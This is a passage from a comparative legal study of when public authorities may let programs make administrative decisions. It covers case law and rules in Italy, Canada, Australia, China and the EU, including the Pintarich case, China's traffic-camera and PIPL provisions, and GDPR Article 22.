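The best-known part of the ruling concerns self-learning algorithms. The Council held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and approval. This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, as commentators sometimes describe it. A model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged does not revise its rules while in use, so the exclusion does not cover it. Most models that authorities buy today are of this kind, including large language models, whose internal settings normally stay fixed between releases.

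Such a model would probably conflict with the duty to explain instead. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists full explanation and full control among the conditions for any fully automated decision. An authority that can only roughly explain why a neural network gave someone a certain score would struggle to meet these conditions, even if the network never changed. The duty to explain therefore excludes more systems than the bar on self-learning.

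### Italy: the algorithm may not be the only basis

Italian authorities make automated decisions, as Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) note, but Italy's Digital Administration Code does not define them. The rules on such decisions came from disputes over teachers' postings. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a program to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some were sent far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted. The ministry could not give the teachers an intelligible explanation.

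The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 in judgment 2270. It accepted automation and thought it well suited to sorting large numbers of standard applications. But it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act, which people must be able to understand and judges must be able to review in full. It also said that officials must exercise their discretion when they design the program, not leave it to the software, and must provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, including unlikely ones. The earlier discussion of rigid procedures suggests that no designer can do this.

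In December 2019, in judgment 8472, the court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. Ferrari Zumbini reads the April judgment as already giving this wider permission, but that reading is hard to reconcile with what the court said about discretion in April. In December, the court balanced the wider permission with general safeguards. People must be able to know that an algorithm exists and how it works, the algorithm must not discriminate, and it must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. The court repeated this in judgment 881 of February 2020.

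The last safeguard, which Italian lawyers call non-exclusivity, requires the involvement of a person who can check, confirm or reject the automated result. The court drew it from the GDPR, but the scholar Simoncini, cited by De Bellis, thinks it protects people considerably more than the GDPR does because the court did not carry over the regulation's exceptions.

It is less clear when an official has to contribute. De Bellis applies the principle to a hypothetical taxpayer who receives an automated penalty, and concludes that the taxpayer could ask for an administrative review. On this reading, the authority could issue the penalty with no official involved, as long as an official would review it on request. A stricter reading would require an official to review every penalty before it is issued. The difference matters most to people who do not complain, because only the stricter reading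 guarantees that an official looks at their penalty.

Parliament seemed to choose the stricter reading in Law 132 of September 2025. Article 14 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves the decision to a person "who remains solely responsible". Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the law in effect rules out fully automated acts, but says it remains to be seen how authorities will apply it. The law may also leave a gap, because it takes its definition of AI from the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A hand-coded program that ranks teachers by points could therefore fall outside Article 14 and still be governed by the older case law. It would be odd if authorities had the most freedom to automate decisions with the simplest programs, though mistakes in those programs are also the easiest to trace.

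### Canada: how much harm a wrong decision could do

Canada's federal government asks a different question. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, a department must assess the likely impact of a system before using it to make or support administrative decisions. The directive then assigns the system to one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effects of its decisions | May the system decide alone? |
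|---|---|---|
| I | Little impact, reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High impact, hard to reverse and ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and permanent | No, a person must make the final decision |

The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times, and its revisions up to 2025 kept the dividing line between levels II and III.

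Departments determine a system's level by answering a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some answers add risk points, for instance because the clients are vulnerable or the algorithm is hard to explain. Each level covers a quarter of the possible score, so a system that scores above 50 percent is at level III or IV and needs a person involved. Other answers earn credit for precautions such as consultation and data checks. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available credit may reduce the system's risk score by 15 percent. That reduction moves a system with a raw score of 55 percent from level III to level II, where it may decide with no person involved.

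This gives departments a reason to take precautions, but it also treats precautions as a substitute for human involvement. Testing and consultation improve a system on average, but they do not help an applicant whose circumstances nobody tested. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, although it must publish the result.

The Canadian approach has the advantage of considering how a decision affects people. A bound decision can be devastating, while few people would insist on a hearing before a human about parking spaces at a government office, even though the official may have complete discretion in allocating them. However, the directive is an internal government policy, not a statute, and it does not apply to provinces or cities, which make many of the decisions people encounter in daily life.

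### Australia: whether a computer's letter is a decision at all

An Australian court case involved a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, who owed the tax office a large sum plus interest and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, described as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and told him that the letter had been a mistake, because the official had not read it before it went out.

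In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The tax office's letter was an outward expression, but nobody had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since decisions are now often made with little or no human thought.

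The majority's approach protects authorities from clerical accidents but harms people who rely on official letters. It could also deprive them of a remedy, because Australian legislation on judicial review generally requires a "decision" to review. An authority would then be better protected the less its officials thought about a case. Someone who received a fully automated refusal would have even less evidence of a decision than Pintarich, who knew that an official had been involved.

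In a similar debate in Germany, some scholars objected that an automated act lacks the declaration of intent that an administrative act supposedly needs. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider this unconvincing, because German law already recognises permits that arise without anyone forming an intention, when an authority fails to answer an application in time. Austria deals with the problem by statute, at least for taxes. Its general procedural law requires the name and signature of the official who approves a written decision, but its federal tax law treats automated decisions as approved by the competent authority.

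Several Australian statutes contain a similar fiction. Social security law, for instance, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats their output as the head's own. *Pintarich* therefore matters most where no such clause applies. These clauses establish who made a decision but give little guidance on which decisions are suitable for a program. The social security clause covers any purpose for which the head may make decisions, with no exception for discretionary ones.

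The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and in late 2024 the government consulted the public on one. Narrower amendments to the Privacy Act are already law. From 10 December 2026, they will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make using personal information. This will help people find out that a program was involved, but the amendments do not require a person to take part in the decision.

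### One refusal under five tests

The tests give different answers when one applies them to the refusal of Maria's housing allowance, assuming that no official acted on her claim.

| Legal system | Could the program refuse her alone? |
|---|---|
| Germany (social benefits code) | Yes, unless something in her case calls for an official, as an explanation of the overtime would |
| France | Yes, if the notice discloses the algorithm, the program uses no sensitive data and the authority can explain it |
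| Italy | Probably not if the program counts as AI; otherwise perhaps, if an official can reverse the refusal on request |
| Canada (federal systems) | Yes at levels I and II, no at levels III and IV |
| Australia | Yes, if a statute treats the program's output as the agency's decision |

Chinese scholars have their own theories about which decisions may be fully automated, and these are also based on both the type of power and the effect on the person.

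### Does the line between bound and discretionary decisions hold?

Despite these differences, the most common dividing line is still between bound and discretionary decisions. Spain has no national ban on automating discretion, but the region of Aragon prohibits automating acts that require subjective criteria, and Conticelli reports similar limits in Catalonia and Andalusia. The distinction is attractive because, if the law leaves only one correct answer, no one loses anything when a program finds it.

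But the facts can be in dispute even when the law leaves no choice. Ferrari Zumbini cites speed-camera fines as an example of bound decisions that a machine can handle from start to finish. That works if the camera has photographed the right car and, in countries that punish the driver and not the owner, if the owner was driving. If the owner says the car had been stolen, the law still fixes the amount of the fine, but someone has to decide whether to believe the owner.

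Estonia has a better rule for this. According to De Bellis, an Estonian authority may issue an order automatically only if a machine can also verify the conditions for making it. A bound decision can fail that test even though it involves no discretion. In Maria's case, a program can verify that 2,550 euros reached her account in March, but it cannot verify from the tax register that this is her regular income. Under the Estonian rule, the program should therefore not refuse her claim.

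De Bellis also describes a hypothetical taxpayer whose income and tax were the same in 2021 and 2022. A data-mining program assesses extra tax and a penalty for fraud for 2022, and the tax office gives the program's result as its only reason. Lawyers in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands would challenge the decision for lack of reasons, and those in Germany and Estonia for lack of proof. Either way, the program's output does not establish the facts on which a bound decision depends.

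Vague legal terms such as "prevailing public interest", which German statutes often use, cause a related difficulty. In German legal theory, such a term usually has one correct meaning in each case, and a court can fully review the authority's reading of it. A decision that depends on the term can therefore count as bound, and section 35a would let a program make that decision if a statute also allowed it. Some scholars want to read the section as excluding these cases. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer sympathise but find no support for that reading in the section's legislative history.

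Language models can apply vague terms, so the usual argument for excluding such terms, that a computer cannot apply them, no longer holds. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the tests in the tax and benefits codes can adapt to such progress, because what counts as a reason for involving an official can change. But a model's ability to interpret a phrase does not settle who should be responsible for the interpretation. Two defensible readings of "public interest" may favour different people, and choosing between them looks very much like discretion, even if German theory calls it something else.

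A discretionary decision also starts to look bound once designers have fixed the weight of every factor, as with China's penalty software. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a city that has a company plan its bus routes. The officials may not notice that they have made a choice. If they accept a single plan, the company's programmers have decided whether saving money matters more than sparing some residents an extra 900 metres to the bus stop. She suggests asking the software for several plans with different weights, so that the officials have to choose.

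British courts can quash a decision if the authority replaced its discretion with a rigid rule, which lawyers there call "fettering". This limits automation even without a statute like section 35a, but only after someone sues. German law has two borderline cases. In one, internal guidelines already tell officials how to use their discretion. In the other, discretion is "reduced to zero" because only one outcome would be lawful in the circumstances. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that automation may be lawful then. But usually a person has to examine the circumstances to establish that there is only one option, which is most of the work that automation was supposed to save.

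Because of such problems, Ferrari Zumbini proposes keeping the old classification and adding a second, which sorts decisions into human, automated and hybrid. Each kind would have its own safeguards. A fully automated procedure, for instance, would need more testing beforehand and easier appeals afterwards. This is a useful way to organise the safeguards, and it corrects the assumption that bound decisions are automated and discretionary ones human. Lawmakers would still need a test to determine which decisions belong in which group.

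Whether an authority may decide with no person involved could depend partly on the effect on the applicant. Section 35a applies equally to grants and refusals, which seems unnecessarily strict for grants. Canada's immigration department has used a program that sorts visitor visa applications and can find routine applicants eligible by itself. An officer still checks whether they are admissible to the country, and the program cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Estonia automatically grants some minor tax benefits. In both cases the applicant loses nothing by not meeting an official, and officials have more time for difficult files.

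A favourable decision can still cause harm. A building permit may take away a neighbour's daylight. German scholars exclude procedures from automation if third parties must take part. Conticelli points out that pandemic aid often came from a limited fund, so an automatic grant to one restaurant could leave less for the next. The applicant can suffer too. If a program wrongly grants Maria the allowance and the authority discovers the error two years later, it may ask for all the money back after she has spent it on rent.

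These cases call for exceptions, but they do not justify treating grants and refusals alike. A sensible rule would let a program grant an application when it can verify every condition and nobody else stands to lose, and would send all other applications to a person. A person should also decide whether to reclaim money, even if a program made the original grant. Under this rule, a caseworker would have reviewed Maria's claim because of her March figures, and nobody would have had to settle first whether "regular income" legally leaves the authority any discretion.

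## How does Chinese law divide decisions between officials and machines?

No national statute in China defines an automated administrative decision. Wang Xixin's *China* (2026) describes the phrase as still an academic term that appears in no formal legal document. No law gives authorities general permission to automate decisions, and none forbids it. Chinese lawyers mostly accept that an authority may automate part of its decision-making, and many authorities already have.

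New legislation is unlikely to change this soon. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which passes most Chinese statutes, listed 34 bills in its 2026 legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026). They include neither an administrative procedure law nor the administrative code that some scholars hope for. The plan lists AI legislation among projects that still need research and drafting. In May 2026 a vice-minister of justice promised only to speed up research on a comprehensive AI law, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法* (2026).

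A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is further along. The NPCSC began its first reading on 25 August 2026, and the public could comment until 26 September, as MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Legal Daily's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) says the drafters wanted its 170 articles to fit with data protection law. If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The police would then send the camera's photograph to a company, which could often dispute it more easily than a driver can.

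For now, the main rules are in two 2021 statutes, the Administrative Penalty Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). Many of the disputes that scholars discuss concern traffic, where the police have a strong reason to automate. China has 470 million motor vehicles and 560 million drivers. In *以科技为擎 培育新质战斗力*, an editorial in a traffic journal under the Ministry of Public Security, Zhao Yujuan (2026) describes the police as badly understaffed and recommends AI as part of the solution.

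### Article 41 and the traffic camera

Article 41 of the NPCSC's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)* applies when an authority uses electronic monitoring equipment to collect evidence for a penalty. Before using the equipment, the authority must put it through a legal and a technical review, which should ensure that it meets the relevant standards, stands in a reasonable place and has clear markings. The authority must also publish the equipment's location. These rules can prevent mistakes that officials would not notice by checking a single photograph later, such as placing a camera at a junction where the road markings mislead drivers.

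After the camera records a violation, the authority must check that the record is authentic, clear, complete and accurate. It may not use the record as evidence if nobody has checked it or if it fails the check. Article 41 does not require the authority to examine the individual record at any other point before penalising someone.

The authority must then promptly tell the person what it believes happened. It must make it easy for the person to look up the record, comment on it and put forward a defence, online or by other means. It may not restrict these rights, even "in a disguised form". An app with a button for paying but no way to object would probably break this rule.

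The right to reply matters because an accurate photograph may leave out the most important fact. A picture of a car beyond the stop line, for example, may not show the ambulance that the driver was letting through. Under Article 33 of the same law, an authority may not normally penalise people who can prove they were not at fault.

Article 41 regulates how an authority obtains evidence and hears the person, but it does not settle whether a program may then issue the penalty. Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础* ("On the legitimacy of automated administration"), and Fu Chuangyu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* ("A typology of when fully automated administration is permissible"), both point out this gap. Article 42 suggests that a program may not issue penalties, because it requires at least two qualified officers to carry them out unless another law makes an exception.

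A dispute from Taizhou, in Jiangsu province, shows how much checking the record can leave undecided. The question was whether a car that had only partly crossed the stop line had run a red light. In 2020 the city's intermediate court held that it had, reasoning that traffic lights protect people who have a green light in the other direction and that even part of a car beyond the line gets in their way.

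The court decided this before Article 41 took effect, but the article would not have resolved the question. Even with an authentic, clear, complete and accurate photograph, an officer would still have had to decide how much of a car must cross the line. Whoever sets up a camera to detect such violations has to make that decision in advance, for every driver who passes it. Fu cites the case to show that even apparently bound decisions involve value judgments.

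Courts give drivers limited help in challenging the technology. In a 2019 Shanghai case about a device that locates cars sounding their horns, the court asked only whether the police had broken the required procedure and whether the system clearly defied logic or science. A driver who suspects an ordinary error therefore depends on the officer who checks the record. Citing earlier research, Shi Lidong (2022) reports in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* ("Human intervention in automated administration") that traffic officers rely heavily on the equipment and usually ignore drivers' objections or examine them only as a formality.

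### Article 24 and the right to refuse

Article 24 of the PIPL also covers decisions other than penalties. If an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made only by automated means. Maria could not rely on Article 41, because her housing allowance does not involve cameras or fines, but she could invoke Article 24.

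Wang argues that the article binds public authorities, although it was not written specifically for them. Article 33 applies the PIPL to state bodies unless the law's section on them provides otherwise, and that section has no special rule on automated decisions. Authorities should therefore owe people the same transparency, fairness and explanations as companies do.

Fu also thinks that Article 24 covers both public and private bodies, but he considers it too general to serve as the legal basis for automating administration. The PIPL protects only individuals' personal information, so it does not help a company when a program rejects its licence application.

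The Chinese provision on the right to refuse is brief compared with its European counterpart. Article 22 of the GDPR lists exceptions in which solely automated decisions are allowed and requires safeguards, such as human intervention, for some of them. The Chinese provision lists no exceptions and does not explain what an authority must do after a refusal. A driver who refuses an automated fine may be content if nothing more happens, but someone like Maria needs an official to decide her claim again.

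The word "only" creates another difficulty. If an officer has approved the photograph under Article 41, the police can argue that they did not make the decision by automated means alone. The driver might then lose the right to refuse, even if the officer just glanced at the screen and never considered the driver's explanation.

Wang worries most that authorities may ignore the law. When people planned to protest over a banking fraud in Henan province in 2022, local officials stopped them from travelling by turning their COVID-19 health codes red. After a public outcry, the only consequence was the demotion of a few low-ranking officials. Wang takes this as a sign that the PIPL has little force against the state. The case is a poor example of the dangers of full automation, though, because officials gave the order, so a right to have an official decide would not have helped the protesters.

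Wang also writes that no Chinese citizen has yet sued the government over automated administrative decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the many judgments that Shi and Fu cite, in which people challenged camera evidence, automatically cancelled licences and fines set by software. Wang may mean only lawsuits that rely on the PIPL, or only disputes over decisions made with no official involved.

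### Police officers who could not change the result

Shi used such judgments to study automation in the police. He chose the police because they began computerising early, with the national Golden Shield programme in 1998, and because hardly any other part of the administration uses automated systems as extensively. He concentrated on partly automated work, where many scholars had assumed that people were in little danger of losing control because officers could still check the software. Court cases describe failures in detail, but they cannot show how often things go wrong, because people do not sue when a system works.

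The clearest example is the sticker showing that a car has passed inspection. By law, the police must issue one if the car meets the national safety standards, and nobody may add further conditions to the inspection. But the Ministry of Public Security designed its software so that officers could not print a sticker until the owner had dealt with all recorded traffic violations. The Supreme People's Court had rejected this condition in 2007. Local police forces lost many lawsuits over it and reported the problem to the ministry, without success. Some could not carry out the judgments against them because the software still blocked printing.

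Shi gives two reasons why officers were so powerless. A 2016 policy required them to handle all cases online except those involving state secrets, so a problem at one step in the software prevented them from going on to the next. They also generally had not built the software themselves. Officers in Shenzhen's Futian district used 70 systems, only 10 of which their own district had developed. Higher authorities ran the others, and local officers could enter data but not change the settings. Zhuhai's traffic police imposed the rigid fines described earlier for the same reason. The local regulation allowed fines of 200 to 500 yuan, but the provincial platform had fixed the amount at 500. A court later held such a fine unlawful because the police had not considered all the relevant circumstances.

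Citizens often ran into trouble because the software did not account for a relevant fact. A police system classed Lu Yafang's car as due for scrapping after it missed three inspections in a row, but it had missed them because someone in a private dispute with Lu was unlawfully holding it. In other cases, the police system cancelled driving licences without giving the holders a chance to respond, or produced notices that identified the violation only by a code number.

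Wrong data could also spread faster than anyone could correct it. In Zhaotong, Yunnan province, someone used Wang Li's identity, and the police mistakenly entered Wang Li in a database of drug users. After a complaint, the local police deleted the entry and issued a certificate about the matter, but other police systems had already copied the information. Wang Li could not get a residence permit and lost a driving licence. The local police asked their superiors three times to remove the remaining data, without success. When other people sued over police records, courts often refused to hear the cases, for instance because they regarded record-keeping as an internal police matter.

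Shi's proposals mostly follow from these cases:

- A case should go to an official if the person objects to automated handling, the system breaks down or an officer thinks the case needs it.
- Software should offer an "other" option and space for officers to type in facts that the designers did not expect.
- Local officers should be able to correct results themselves. The system would log their changes, and they would report their decisions to the next level up.
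- If an official's decision conflicts with the program's, the official's should prevail, and the official should update every system that holds the old result.
- People should be able to sue the authority that designed or maintains a faulty system, and courts should have wider powers to change an automated decision themselves.

He also wants officers to have a duty, as German authorities do, to investigate beyond what the equipment records. He thinks this duty could be derived from Chinese civil servants' existing duty to be diligent.

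The sticker cases strongly support giving local officers more control, because the officers knew what the law required and lacked only a way to enter it. Shi's rule for lawsuits is less convincing. Under it, if someone sues the local police over a fault that lies entirely in the system, the judge should advise them to sue the system's operator instead, and dismiss the case if they do not. It would be fairer to let people sue the police and the operator together, since people outside the police can rarely tell whether an officer or the software caused a mistake.

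### Who can approve automation?

Shi's proposals deal with systems that authorities already use. Other scholars ask whose approval a new system should need. One answer is that the authority itself should approve it. Li reports that this view is common among American scholars, some of whom argue that agencies receive power from legislatures because of their expertise, so they should also use that expertise to vet new technology. Li objects that an agency cannot give itself powers that the legislature never granted. The sticker software illustrates the problem, since the ministry that added the unlawful condition would also have reviewed it.

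Another answer is to rely on the affected person's consent, which respects people's control over their own data. Chinese traffic authorities have often done this. In a 2018 case from Chengdu, a driver dealt with a violation at a self-service machine only because the queue at the counter was long, then challenged the reliability of the photographs and complained of having had no chance to respond. Fu takes the driver's reason for using the machine as evidence that such consent may not be free. He makes the same point about health codes, which were officially voluntary but which people needed to travel, work or see a doctor.

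People who consent can also lose more than they expect. In 2023 a court in Xi'an treated a driver's payment through the police app as acceptance of the alleged facts, because the app included an instruction for drivers who disagreed to go to a police office. Li doubts that many users read the app's service agreement and privacy policy, each nearly ten chapters long, or understand what they are giving up.

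Several Chinese scholars prefer to let the legislature choose which decisions machines can make, as section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act does. Li and Fu both think that requiring this for every decision would slow down useful automation. Fu sees no need for a special law before an authority can issue a simple certificate online, and fears that separate permissions for every kind of decision would create a "jungle of rules". Legal authorisation also doesn't guarantee a good procedure, as South Africa's grant regulations showed.

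Some authorities limit automation to easy cases. Xi'an, for instance, selects matters with clear criteria, machine-readable documents and no need for a site visit. Fu argues that the boundary between easy and difficult cases moves as technology improves, and that the rule does not settle who should draw it.

### Li Qing's test of existing authority

Li therefore uses each of these forms of approval for different systems. She asks whether a system exceeds the authority that legislation has already given. It does if the agency no longer controls the decision, or if automation interferes with people's rights in a new way.

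| What the system does | Li's example | Approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Helps officials without a new interference with rights | Software that suggests the size of a fine | The authority's own review |
| Helps officials and collects personal data | Traffic cameras | A law, a regulation, or a ministry or local government rule |
| Helps officials, collects data and reduces procedural rights | The national traffic app, "12123" | A national law, a State Council regulation or a local regulation |
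| Replaces officials and provides a benefit | Shenzhen's instant approvals | The applicant's consent |
| Replaces officials and restricts rights | Singapore's electronic road pricing | Specific authorisation in the legislation that created the power |

Drivers can use the 12123 app to look up violations and pay fines. Li thinks a ministry rule cannot authorise the app, because the app reduces drivers' opportunity to respond. The Ministry of Public Security tried to authorise it with such a rule in 2020, so by her test the app lacked a sufficient legal basis.

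Li is more lenient about cameras, and her position here is harder to defend. Article 41 allows monitoring equipment "in accordance with laws and administrative regulations", which in Chinese law normally means statutes and State Council regulations. Li reads this together with Article 26 of the PIPL, which refers more loosely to "relevant" state rules, and concludes that a ministry or local government rule is enough. But the Administrative Penalty Law elsewhere gives each of these kinds of legislation a different power to create penalties, so it would be strange if Article 41 ignored the distinction.

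A greater weakness is that the classification depends on how people actually use a system. Li considers penalty calculators harmless because officials can correct the result. Officials in Nanjing and Zhuhai could not, although the software officially only assisted them. Under Li's test, such a system would exceed existing authority, but the agency that first reviews it would have little reason to admit this.

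Instant approvals raise a similar problem if the same program can also refuse applications. An applicant who agreed to a quick answer may then lose a benefit without an official looking at the claim. Li acknowledges that her categories are ideal types and that people will disagree about where some systems belong. It would help to classify a system by the worst result it can produce on its own.

### Fu Chuangyu's stricter conditions for machine learning

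Fu considers Li's approach too formal. He would permit full automation if the decision is still attributable to the authority and the system can do the job lawfully, professionally, fairly and responsibly. He also defines full automation more broadly than usual, including systems that determine the legal result after an official has entered the facts. Some of the decisions he discusses are therefore human-computer collaborative decisions.

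His conditions depend on how the program reaches its result. For bound decisions, notice and consent are normally enough, and anyone who does not consent can ask for an official. The same applies if an official has already made the difficult judgment. Shenzhen, for example, automatically grants household registration to applicants whom a government department has already certified as "high-level talent". The legislature could drop the consent requirement if the effect on people is small and the gain in efficiency is large.

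Fu requires legal authorisation, not just consent, when the program itself applies an authority's guidelines on vague terms or discretion, as in an automated speeding fine based on a discretion benchmark. This is because such guidelines may conflict with the statute or leave out important circumstances. Unlike Li, he doesn't insist that the authorisation come from the legislation that created the power. The State Council or the responsible ministry could provide it by interpreting the existing law.

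Machine learning must meet the strictest conditions, because the system derives its own patterns from past cases. Fu worries that outside companies usually design these systems, that the systems may overlook what is unusual about an individual, and that errors or bias in the training data may affect the results. He would require authorisation at the same legal level as the original power. The authorisation would have to state the public interest served, the types of decision covered and the data needed, and provide for risk assessment and human intervention. He expects legislatures to authorise such systems more readily for benefits than for penalties, and more readily for small fines than for detention.

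Fu tested the Chinese language model DeepSeek on a real pollution case from Gansu province, in which a small company had left about 4,000 tonnes of coal uncovered. The model found the right law, weighed the circumstances and proposed a fine of 65,000 yuan. The environmental authority had imposed 48,000. Fu regards the two amounts as close, but the model's fine was 35 percent higher. A single case is also weak evidence of reliability, and Fu had selected and described the relevant facts for the model. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still need to check whether the company had really cleaned up.

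Fu would treat a decision as void if the authority skipped the consent he requires. Courts have been much more lenient. In a 2017 case, a police system had marked a car for scrapping, and Shenzhen's vehicle office cancelled its number plates without notifying the owner. The court called the lack of notice a minor procedural violation and let the cancellation stand.

Fu's typology is hard to apply to his own example of the stop line. If running a red light is a bound matter, the driver's consent is enough to automate the fine. But someone first had to decide whether it counts when only part of the car crosses the line, and once the police write that answer into a guideline, the same fine seems to need legal authorisation. A ministry that wants to automate its work could also authorise itself by interpreting the law, which weakens the requirement and brings back the problem of self-review.

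Fu's special treatment of machine learning is reasonable, since such systems are harder to inspect. But simple programs can do as much damage, as Robodebt did with a single arithmetic division. Under his conditions, an authority would need a detailed statute before it let a language model decide claims based on people's explanations, while a ministry's interpretation could be enough for a formula that leaves those explanations out.

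## When does EU data protection law treat a decision as the machine's alone?

Like the PIPL, the GDPR protects people against decisions made only by automated means, which lawyers call solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR is more detailed than the Chinese rule, and the EU's highest court has read it broadly. Article 22 can cover a decision even if a bank clerk or caseworker signed it at the end.

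If a decision counts as solely automated, the organisation making it needs a specific legal ground. It must also tell people that the decision is automated, explain how the program works and normally let them ask for a human to intervene. Otherwise, people have only their ordinary data protection rights and whatever rights national administrative law gives them. The GDPR binds public authorities as well as companies, but a separate EU directive covers the police and prosecutors when they deal with crime.

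### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link the French government's files on its citizens through a single identification number. The scandal led to a data protection law in January 1978, and today's EU rule derives from Article 2 of that law. Article 2 applied to decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile of someone's personality. Authorities and companies could use a profile, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

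This law would have covered a fraud score, which assesses behaviour. It would probably not have covered Maria's refusal, because comparing her income with a limit involves no judgment about her conduct or character.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread the idea to all member states. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that affected them legally or significantly if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had explained in 1992 that computer output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This describes automation bias well, but Article 15 was a poor remedy because organisations could avoid it by adding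 a human decision-maker. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person at the lender still had to decide.

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. It added consent as an exception, restricted the use of sensitive data and named human intervention as a safeguard. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text covers only those based "solely" on it.

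### Decision, "solely" and effect

Article 22 applies if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects that person "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 of its preamble states that the term may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision need not be a formal administrative act.

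A decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee only passes on the program's result. A separate body of law has developed on how much more a reviewer must do.

The third condition is easy to meet in public administration. The EU data protection authorities' joint guidelines on Article 22, issued before the GDPR took effect, give the refusal of a housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. A non-legal effect can also count if it seriously changes someone's circumstances or shuts them out of something important. However, like the PIPL, the GDPR protects individuals but not companies.

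There is some doubt about whether Article 22 covers simple programs. It refers to automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that profiling is only one form of such processing, and the guidelines treat a fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence as automated decision-making without profiling. But recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of a person. If that description limited the article, many hand-coded programs would fall outside it, including the one that refused Maria. The article's wording supports the broader reading, and so does common sense, since a refusal is no easier to live with when the program only compared two numbers.

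Lawyers also used to disagree about whether people had to invoke Article 22, because it gives them a "right" and people normally have to exercise a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this in December 2023 by calling the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never complains. This is a large advantage over a right to refuse, like the one in Chinese law, because many people don't know that a program decided their case.

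### The exception that authorities use

There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

In practice, authorities depend on a law that authorises the decision. They rarely decide on benefits or fines under a contract, and consent is not much use to them either. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, for example when a public authority asks for it. Several of the Chinese proposals for automating benefits based on notice and consent would therefore be difficult to adopt in the EU.

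That law must also contain "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, but Article 22 does not list them. It guarantees human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. On a literal reading, a parliament could have authorised automated refusals without any right to human intervention.

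The CJEU closed this gap in the same 2023 judgment. Relying on recital 71, it held that an authorising law must provide at least for those three rights. The law must also oblige the organisation to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data, keep the data secure and prevent discrimination. The law cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and using no more data than necessary.

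Some national laws guarantee less than this. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows automated decisions without profiling where they are necessary for a legal duty or a public task. It spells out the three rights for private organisations but lets authorities choose suitable measures, on the assumption that ordinary administrative law protects people well enough. That assumption may hold if an official decides each objection afresh. It would not hold for an appeal like South Africa's, where applicants could not submit new evidence, because people who cannot mention the relevant fact have not really expressed their point of view.

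The required human intervention can also come after the decision, on request. If a valid law authorised the automated refusal of Maria's claim, EU data protection law would guarantee her access to a person, but it would not require a person to make the initial decision.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which a solely automated decision may use only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The GDPR would therefore let a country automate decisions on disability allowances if its parliament passed a law that met these conditions, although French law does not allow it.

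### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

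SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

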